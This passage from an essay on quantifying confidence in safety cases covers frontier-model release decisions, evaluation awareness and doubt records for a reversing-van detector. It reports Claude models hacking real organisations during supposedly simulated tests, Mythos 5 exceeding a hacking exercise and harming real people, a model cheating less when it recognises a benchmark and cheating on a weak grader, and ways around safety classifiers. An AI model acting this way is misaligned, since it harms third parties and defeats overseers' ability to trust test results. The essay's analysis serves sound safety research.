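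A contained subclaim removes only doubts that another subclaim has already removed, so the assessor uses the higher of the two confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case except as a cautious estimate when the evidence is diverse but nobody can justify assuming it is independent.

Cumulative subclaims build on each other, so the assessor multiplies together the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby put the cyber fragment in this group. They consider the product exactly right here because revising the safety case within five days of detection presupposes detection. The product is 0.218 before the condition about delays between steps is applied and 0.17 afterward, so the new method does not change the result from Barrett and colleagues.

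Strictly, that is the confidence that the developer meets all three deadlines. The seven-day claim could be true even if the developer misses one. For example, detection in two days, revision in three and shutdown in one would take only six days. Confidence in the seven-day claim should therefore be somewhat higher than the product, and a better argument would estimate the total time directly.

The relation between the subclaims can affect the result more than the confidence in any of them. The table applies each calculation to the same three figures, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, without side conditions:

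| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 0.30 |
| Cumulative | Multiply the confidences | 0.43 |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | Take the average | 0.77 |
| Contained | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Diverse | Multiply the doubts | 0.99 |

A diagram of the argument may look the same in all five rows, with one claim above three others. Herd and colleagues note that the usual notations have clear symbols but largely informal meanings. Developers who want a high figure have an incentive to call their subclaims diverse, so they should have to defend that description as carefully as the test results. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws, because people who build a case for their own model tend to reason towards the answer they want.

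### A plausible number from an implausible argument

The main criticism of such calculations predates both versions of Assurance 2.0. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques in a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They worried that decision-makers would trust a figure because it came from a calculation. Most of the proposers had supported their technique with one example that gave a plausible answer. The best evidence beyond that was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts' opinions.

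Graydon and Holloway took the proposers' own examples, changed some of the inputs and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence in favour of those two.

In one counterexample, a system is claimed to be safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the technique gave 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway then reduced the 85% to 0.01%, which means the assessor is almost certain that hazards are missing. Confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, so a regulator could not tell from that figure that the argument had failed.

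Bloomfield and Rushby have two answers. First, they calculate confidence only after assessors have checked the logic, dealt with the defeaters and accepted every claim as true, and nobody would accept a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete. Second, their formula multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list. If confidence in the rest is 90%, the result is 76.5% with the original list and 0.009% with the bad one. Both answers are convincing for this example.

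The first answer works less well when a claim is doubtful but not hopeless. If an argument has 20 partitioned subclaims of equal weight, 19 with 99% confidence and one with 60%, the average is still 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their method is not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and rely on the earlier check to catch it. Someone then has to decide whether 60% is enough to accept a claim as true, and Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold. The cyber fragment has this problem because it includes a detection claim at 60% with an unanswered defeater. A strict assessor would have stopped before calculating anything, and Barrett and colleagues continued only by assuming that the remaining doubt was minor.

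Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the old rules as a supplement, because weak subclaims have a large effect on their results. The product for the same 20 subclaims is about 50%, and an assessor who saw it beside the average of 97% would know to look for the weak one.

High confidence may also depend very little on the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use invented figures to calculate that a program that has passed its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct. But in their example, an incorrect program would also pass about a third of the time. The same figures imply that the program was already about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing, so most of the confidence came from the starting assumption. They therefore ask assessors to consider both the final figure and how much the evidence changes their belief.

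Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an alternative that avoids estimating probabilities. Assessors report how many of the known defeaters they have eliminated, such as "3 of 4". This is easier to check, but if nobody thought of the most important defeater, the count can be high even though the claim is probably false.

Avoiding numbers is also risky. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, before which officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. They now recommend the calculations mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

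That modest use is easier to defend than releasing a model because its safety case scored 95%. Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relied on these scores for such decisions. The derivations and worked examples in Bloomfield and Rushby's report show that the new method avoids some known mistakes. To find out whether claims rated at 95% are true about 95% of the time, researchers would need a long record of past ratings and outcomes, like the weather forecaster's.

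## Releasing frontier models when the tests are in doubt

Developers of frontier models have no long record of past ratings from which to judge how far to trust a safety case, but they still have to decide about each release. Sometimes the tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, and the developer adds safeguards in case it is. In other cases, a model does well in its safety tests but may have recognised them as tests, and the developer has to judge how far to trust the good result.

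### Protections that Claude Opus 4 may not have needed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties the protections around a model to what the model can do. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must then have the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

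When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model had reached this threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including some about acquiring viruses. Its behaviour in sessions with experts was also more worrying, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These results compare models with each other but do not show whether a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4, which Anthropic was still evaluating at release.

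Under the policy, as Anthropic explained in its announcement, the stronger protections apply both to a model that has reached a threshold and to one that the company has not yet shown to be far enough below it. To release a model without these protections, Anthropic therefore needs evidence that the model is far enough below the threshold. It had accepted that claim for Sonnet 3.7 but could not accept it for Opus 4. This did not prove the claim false for Opus 4, and Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

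Separate language models called classifiers scan Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic pays people who find ways around them. It also uses more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy without the classifiers.

Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Adopting ASL-3 as a precaution does not support that claim, because ASL-3 would have been too weak if the tests had badly understated what Opus 4 could do. The company still relied on its measurements to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

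### What "High" meant for ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies it as "High" for biological and chemical capability, a level that OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Its test results were mixed:

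| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert, at 42% |
| Questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
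| Ten questions needing a thorough literature search | 4 right | An earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5 |

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version without safety refusals. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but inexperienced users would still need practical skills. Some of the details it gave were wrong in ways that could delay even semi-experienced people by months. OpenAI said it chose the classification because its previous models had already been close to "High", and several small improvements can together cross the threshold.

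Some of these results are weak evidence in either direction. A model no better than o3 would correctly answer at least four of the ten literature questions up to 5% of the time. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that set those questions, also found that the agent's behaviour seemed to change during two of its other tests. The agent began answering after about 15 seconds instead of searching at length, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI also says that better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that the tests missed, and that an agent can score too high if it finds the answers online.

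OpenAI also warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow. It calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which accounts for luck in the attempts but not in the choice of problems. Suppose a test has ten problems, and the model solves four of them on every attempt and the other six on none. Resampling gives 40% every time, so the interval has no width. If the ten problems are a sample of all the problems the testers might have set, the same result is compatible with a success rate from 12% to 74%.

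The classification came with safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), the agent refuses prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems flag suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI later classified its model gpt-5-thinking as "High" in almost the same wording, again without definitive evidence.

### How little doubt is enough

A simple calculation shows why a developer can reasonably add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless. Let p be the assessor's probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss that they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth their cost when

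p × L > C

If L is 50 times C, any p above 2% justifies the safeguards. Someone who knows these figures and learns that the developer has switched the safeguards on can infer that p is at least 2%, but not that the model is probably dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, interprets the "High" label this way, as OpenAI's belief that there is a risk. A reader who mistook the label for a test result would attribute to OpenAI a finding it did not make.

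Unfortunately, if more tests would lower p from 20% to 5%, the formula still gives the same decision, so the developer has little immediate reason to pay for them.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It gives this rating in words, not as a probability like the one calculated for cyber misuse. In April 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and considered that standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models.

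By September the rating for new models had changed from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of 481 million found nothing else as serious.

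In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The rating is therefore higher because the assessor was more doubtful. Doubt raised the estimate of a small risk here, as it did for the twelve experts who judged a safety function.

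### Tests that a model may recognise

Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes that the company's investigations found this model more aware of its situation than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

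In 96% of runs in UK AISI's test of a pre-release version, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated or behaved differently as a result.

Anthropic has a narrower measure, which cheema's post examines. Investigators look at readouts of the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and count different things, so they don't conflict. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness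 changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a rough attempt to measure such an effect. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards against misuse. In a task built to tempt models into cheating, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%).

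The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work. On a different task with a weakness in its grading, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway. The result shows that knowledge of a test can greatly affect this model's behavior in at least one setting, but it does not establish how much to adjust the results of Anthropic's own tests.

### What a good score still supports

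Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model behaves well everywhere and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. A model of the first kind would pass a set of safety tests 99% of the time. If the tests look like ordinary use, a model of the second kind would pass only 20% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability that the model is of the second kind from 10% to about 2%. If a model of the second kind can recognise nearly every test, it would pass 95% of the time, and a pass lowers that probability only to 9.6%.

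A pass is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, but it isn't evidence of bad behaviour. It lowers the doubt slightly, and any further confidence comes from the starting belief and other evidence. A model's awareness that it is being tested need not involve deceit. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers studied the effect in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, concluded that it was not malicious, and compared it to people behaving better when someone is watching.

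The measured rate of bad behaviour also limits how bad the unrecognised cases can be. Let a be the share of test runs that the model treats as tests, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in them, and r₀ its rate in the others:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

If the measured rate is 1% and the model treated 43% of the runs as tests, the rate in the other runs can be at most about 1.8%. If it treated 96% of the runs as tests, the rate in the others could be anything from zero to 25%. An assessor who can identify the runs that the model did not treat as tests should report them separately, even if there are few.

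Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly takes real people for part of a test can do real harm, as Mythos 5 did in the original exercise.

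More realistic tests would help. UK AISI has developed a tool that imitates the environments in which people use models. The tool reduces the problem only to the extent that models fail to recognise the imitation, so someone also has to measure how often they recognise it.

### How sure a language model is of its answers

Doubt about a test is different from a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not of the fact it expresses. If a model gives 60% to "Ghent" and 30% to "Gent", two spellings of the same city's name, it gives the city 90% in total. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, but the figure it writes, such as 95%, is itself generated text and may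 not match the token probabilities.

Either kind of figure can be well or badly calibrated. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise where teams used it for demanding scientific work. For example, it overestimated how original a small variation on existing work was. Graders judged this without comparing stated percentages with results, so the finding shows the direction of the error but not its size. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants nevertheless said that they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Poor calibration therefore does not prove that a model gives little help.

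Good calibration would not show that a test was valid. A model may be 99% sure of its answer to a virology question and be right, but people who get such answers may still be unable to grow a virus. The model's probability applies only to its answer, so it can't resolve an assessor's doubt about whether such answers indicate danger.

A test's answer key can be wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, ChatGPT agent got 91.4% right and 7.9% wrong, while o3 got 95.4% right. OpenAI investigated the lower score and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible errors in the key, such as facts taken from an inaccurate Wikipedia page. If the agent had given a correct answer with 99% confidence and the key was wrong, a calibration check would have counted the answer as overconfident. The remedy is to correct the key, but OpenAI could not have determined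 from the agent's confidence whether the agent or the key was wrong.

### Where outside reviewers disagree

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) outlines the company's argument that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The argument combines four smaller claims, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training actually used, and the results of the alignment assessment. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the claims supporting one another. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the fourth claim is weaker, and the conclusion depends more on the other three.

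Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. He also agrees that the model has not crossed Anthropic's second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but he wants the company to say what result would have crossed it. He disputes Anthropic's decision about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and outside tests were consistent with this. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times.

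The central estimate, 1.9, is just below a doubling, and the upper end is well above it. An estimate of 1.9 is too low to show that the model has crossed the threshold, but too high to show that it is far enough below, which is what Anthropic had to show for Opus 4. So part of the disagreement is about which claim Anthropic has to support with evidence, and a more exact measurement might not end it.

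XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in the hacking exercise, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A low rate of attacks alone can't settle this, since both explanations predict it. It would be more useful to compare runs in which the models suspect a test with runs in which they don't.

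Other reviewers question how far developers can rely on testing before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review. The institute therefore wants control to depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

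Reviewers also depend on what developers publish. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical blog post about OpenAI's system card, calls claims that the company met its security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that system cards may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because people write them in a hurry and increasingly with AI. They want the people who decide on a release to show that they can explain and challenge the argument, and to state what they do not understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them.

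### What precaution costs

Acting before the evidence is complete is easiest to justify when a missed danger would cause severe harm that is hard to undo. In 2025 Anthropic also argued for acting early because it wanted the protections ready before a model clearly needed them and expected to improve them with experience. If it had waited for proof that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, it would have been trying the first version of its classifiers on real users when mistakes mattered most.

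Much of the burden of blocking dangerous questions falls on people who mean no harm. Suppose that users send ten million questions about biology, 100 of which are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Anthropic expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic and the extra computing cost to be moderate. It also exempts some organisations it has vetted. For Opus 5.5, it nevertheless chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms.

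A developer that adds safeguards because it cannot measure the danger still has to show that the safeguards work, much as SMIRK's developers had to show that their monitor rejected the right images. Testers found a small number of potentially effective ways around the Opus 4 classifiers, for example, though Anthropic says it can fix them.

Precaution can also replace measurement. Under the formula above, a developer that has put the safeguards on has little reason to find out whether a model is really over the threshold, and it can carry a label such as "High" from one model to the next without settling the question. A developer that stops measuring will know less when it has to decide about the next threshold, where existing safeguards may not be enough. Anthropic at least kept the question open for Opus 4 by committing to keep evaluating the model and naming the finding that would allow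 it to remove the protections.

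## How to record each kind

A label such as "High" doesn't show whether a developer added safeguards because a test found a problem or because the tests were inconclusive. The people who decide about the next model will need to know the reason, as will anyone who takes over a pedestrian detector and its old test reports. Safety engineers have several methods for recording such reasons, but they developed most of them for software that gives no confidence score, so the methods often have no fixed place for a machine-learning component's own uncertainty.

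### Two arguments and the points that join them

Most safety cases contain a single argument that mixes claims about the system with reasons for trusting the evidence. Hawkins and colleagues think this makes the argument long and rambling and its weaknesses easy to miss, so they recommend writing two separate arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, such as "the detector finds pedestrians at 50 metres", and each claim has a direct role in preventing a hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, such as "the testers followed the procedure".

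Assurance claim points are numbered marks on the links in a diagram of the safety argument, and each leads to its own part of the confidence argument. For example, a small diagram for a car's emergency brake might have at the top the claim that the car brakes in time for pedestrians on town roads. Lines connect this claim to a description of town roads at one side and to two smaller claims below, that the detector finds pedestrians at 50 metres and that the car can stop within 40 metres. Another line connects the detector claim to a test report. Point 1, on the lines to the two smaller claims, leads to the reasons for thinking that detection and braking are enough. Point 2, on the line to the description, leads to the reasons for thinking that it fits the roads where people will drive the car. Point 3, on the line to the test report, leads to the reasons for trusting the tests.

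At each point, the developers give their reasons for believing the assertion, list the assurance deficits they have found, and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. They can accept a deficit because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to turn up, or because such evidence would barely weaken the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues use an invented insulin pump as an example. One deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. The developers accept it because nobody has reported such faults and tests of the finished pump would reveal errors in the document. Another is that patients might alter their pumps. The developers accept this partly because the pump's own checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm. If an engineer later removed those checks, the change to the pump would also reopen a doubt about the argument, so the two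 records need a link.

If a deficit is unacceptable, developers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues also want them to check whether several lines of argument share the same deficit.

Graydon, a co-author of the 2011 proposal, later found a problem with points like number 2. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* explains that the usual notation for these diagrams defines "context" in ways that allow several readings and conflict with the guidance for two-part arguments. If readers understand the description of town roads differently, they may be more confident in the car's safety than they should be.

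Neither argument has a set place for a detector's scores, but the division between them suggests one. If braking depends on the scores, the claim that they are calibrated is about the system and belongs in the safety argument. Doubt about the images used to check the calibration belongs in the confidence argument.

### Methods for components that learn

AMLAS, the guide that SMIRK's developers followed, covers a machine-learning component in six stages, from its role in the system to its deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The detector's developers translate these requirements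 into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and must then argue that meeting the target is enough. Mean average precision summarises how well a detector finds and places objects. It depends on the order of the detector's confidence scores, not their size, so a detector with badly calibrated scores could reach 0.90, and none of the example's requirements covers calibration.

AMLAS covers doubts about the argument much more fully. In its example, the car is for British roads, but the images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera. The developers remove signs that British drivers never see, and argue that the cameras are comparable. But these answers appear in the same argument as the detector's results, where the claim that the detector meets a requirement rests on its test score, the suitability of the test images and the test platform's resemblance to the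 real one. Paterson and colleagues say that separate confidence arguments may be appropriate for the context, but leave them out of their pattern to keep it clear.

Under AMLAS, developers check the deployed component's performance and watch for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. When a team applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard nobody had listed, which was that the tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The team reopened its hazard analysis, which a check on classification accuracy alone would not have prompted.

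Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote templates for autonomous systems for a British defence laboratory. One template starts with a claim that already has a confidence level, perhaps from statistics, and adds a branch for other doubts. The assessor then works out a revised confidence level. This often takes no arithmetic, because the developers deal with the doubts until they no longer matter and the original confidence level stands.

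The templates also include a table of 18 defeaters for a machine-learning sensor, showing which part of the argument each one affects and possible remedies. The table is a good starting list, but it mixes faults in the sensor, such as instability when the input changes slightly, with faults in the evidence, such as defective test equipment. It has no column for who should act on a doubt or when to review it. The report also uses "confidence" for both belief in a claim and a figure that the model calculates for its own output.

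Assurance 2.0 is stricter about the argument. Every step needs a side condition that makes the conclusion follow. If developers argue hazard by hazard, for example, the side condition is that their list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a claim as unsupported while any defeater against it is unanswered. They sort doubts by risk. Developers have to remove or reduce significant doubts, which don't count as residual. Minor residual doubts may be tolerable singly but not in large numbers. For example, ten program warnings that only a person could check might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. Negligible doubts do no harm even together. Barrett and colleagues add a category for doubts about conditions outside the developer's control, which need monitoring after release.

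*Assurance 2.0*, the original manifesto, shows how easily a record can lose the distinction between kinds of doubt. Its example is a system that has passed a long series of random tests. One branch of the argument gives the statistical confidence from the number of tests, and another deals with doubts about the test procedure. A reader can see that more tests would help only the first branch. A later version combines both in one probability model, which produces a single confidence figure. The model can account for how the doubts interact, but a reader can't tell from the figure alone whether to order more tests or check the procedure. All these doubts are the assessor's. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional computer systems, so they don't treat a component's own scores separately.

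### Standards and the EU code

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, is one of a family of standards that set objectives and largely leave the means to the developer, as Bloomfield and colleagues note. It calls for a safety case and safety performance indicators. One of these indicators, the number of low-confidence classifications, is measured on the component but counts as evidence against a claim in the argument. A developer who records it only in the engineering log may never reconsider that claim, and recording it only in the safety case may lead them to overlook a fault in the camera.

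ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument about the AI system, supported by evidence on requirements, data, testing and operation. Developers who follow it still have to decide whether to record doubts about the data in that argument or separately.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, in which they justify why its risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is an unusually clear demand for a list of reopening events. But the code also asks for a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, shortcomings in the assessment and safeguards that fail. A developer could widen the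 margin because testers failed to bring out everything a model can do, or because people can get around its classifiers. Unless the report gives the reason, a reader can't tell whether better tests or better classifiers would allow a smaller margin.

### How 19 practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, asked people who work on real systems which methods they use. They invited 29 of their professional contacts and interviewed 19, who had worked in this field for 16 years on average. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions and followed up on their answers. Two analysts independently labelled each passage of the transcripts, agreeing on 57% of the detailed labels at first and 97% after discussion.

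All 19 practitioners relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had searched for defeaters and nine had used checklists, some based on UL 4600. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one positively.

Some people doubted that the methods work, and feared that managers would trust a number because engineers' numbers are usually reliable. Others thought that an argument contains too much detail to reduce to a few figures, or that experts can't reliably turn their judgement into inputs for the methods. One imagined having to defend "86% confidence" to a regulator. Ten people had trouble interpreting results, such as whether 0.82 is enough to release the system, or whether 0.87 would be.

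Thirteen also named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence by any method. Diemert and colleagues mention one numerical method that needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of an argument and three for each higher claim. An industrial safety case can have about 500 elements, so someone would have to choose and defend 1,500 to 2,000 numbers.

Eleven of the 13 critics knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system, so the interviews are better evidence of the methods' reputation than of their performance. However, the critics' main worry is consistent with Graydon and Holloway's finding that such methods can give implausible results. The popularity of review doesn't show that it works, and one practitioner thought people relied on it too much. Another described a company that had written safety cases for several releases before it first searched for defeaters.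 The company then found about 25 previously unnoticed problems, about 12 of which were hard to fix. This is a single anecdote, but it is a good reason to give reviewers a written list of doubts.

### A record for one detector

Suppose a delivery van has a detector that looks for people behind it as it reverses in depots. The detector draws a box around each possible person and gives the box a score. The developers claim that the van fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. In staged tests, it failed to stop in 2 of 7,000 encounters by day and 1 of 1,000 at night. The tests had the same mix of day and night encounters as normal work. These results are just enough for 95% confidence in the claim, provided that the tests represent the depots.

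The component table describes what the detector's uncertainty means and what the van does about it:

| | Component record | Link |
|---|---|---|
| **C1. Meaning of the score** | Estimated probability that a box in one camera frame contains a person | |
| **C2. Calibration at scores near 0.05** | Boxes that contained a person: 100 of 2,000 in dry daylight (5%), 30 of 500 in daytime rain (6%), 12 of 100 at night (12%) | A1 |
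| **C3. Threshold** | The van stops at a score of 0.10 or more by day, and 0.04 or more at night | A1 |
| **C4. Fallback** | From 0.01 up to the threshold, the van slows to 2 km/h and an ultrasonic sensor decides whether to stop | |
| **C5. Runtime monitor** | If the image is much darker or more blurred than the training images, the van stops until somebody guides it. The monitor caught 47 of 50 muddy lenses in tests | A3 |

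The developers want the van to stop whenever there is at least a 10% chance of a person in the box. At night, even a box with a score of 0.05 has more than a 10% chance of containing a person, so they set a lower score threshold for the night.

The argument table lists doubts about the claim and what people are doing about them:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubt** | All the night data come from one brightly lit depot | The tests used standing dummies, but staff crouch to pick up parcels | Testers tried mud on the lens, but not frost or scratches |
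| **Claim and step affected** | Failure rate at night: evidence | Failure rate overall: inference from dummies to staff | Monitor catches obscured lenses: evidence |
| **Source** | Outside reviewer, from the data log | Safety engineer, on a visit to a depot | Camera supplier |
| **Likely effect** | The main claim is false if the van misses more than about 6 in 1,000 people at night | Unknown, possibly large | Small, because drivers check the lens before each shift |
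| **Action** | Collect data at three darker depots. Until then, no night reversing except at the tested depot | Test with crouching dummies before release | Accept as a residual doubt |
| **Owner** | Head of testing | Safety engineer | Fleet manager |
| **Reopen if** | A depot changes its lighting or a van moves to a new depot | A van nearly hits somebody who is crouching | A driver finds an obscured lens that caused no alarm |
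| **Link** | C2, C3 | None | C5 |

The figure of 6 in 1,000 comes from the test results. One-eighth of the reversing happens at night, and the failure rate by day is 2 in 7,000. If q is the failure rate at night, the overall rate is 7/8 × 2/7,000 + q/8, which reaches 1 in 1,000 when q is 6 in 1,000. Developers can often fill in the "likely effect" row this way, by working out how bad the truth would have to be for the claim to fail. They then don't have to put a probability on the doubt, which most of the practitioners would be reluctant to do.

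A2 has no link because nothing in the component table is relevant to it. The detector could give every standing dummy a perfect score and still miss people who crouch.

### One set of images, two entries

The 100 night boxes are relevant to both tables. C2 records that people were in 12% of them, and A1 records why that figure might be wrong elsewhere. Without the link between these entries, an assessor could easily count the same thing twice.

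The engineers have already responded to the poor calibration of the night scores by changing the threshold, so an assessor who also lowers confidence in the main claim for that reason counts the problem twice. Only the use of data from a single depot is still a reason for doubt. Herd and Burton's discount for calibration caused a similar problem with the traffic signs. An assessor might also count good news twice. The engineers chose the night threshold using images from the bright depot, then tested the van there with only one failure in 1,000. The calibration check and the test depend on the same lamps, so they are not independent support.

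The link should therefore be only a pointer and add no support to the argument. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes software that works this way. Users can put links to other parts of the case in the text of a claim, and the software ignores them when it checks the logic or calculates confidence. In a drone example, such links show where the existing safety argument already meets a standard's objectives.

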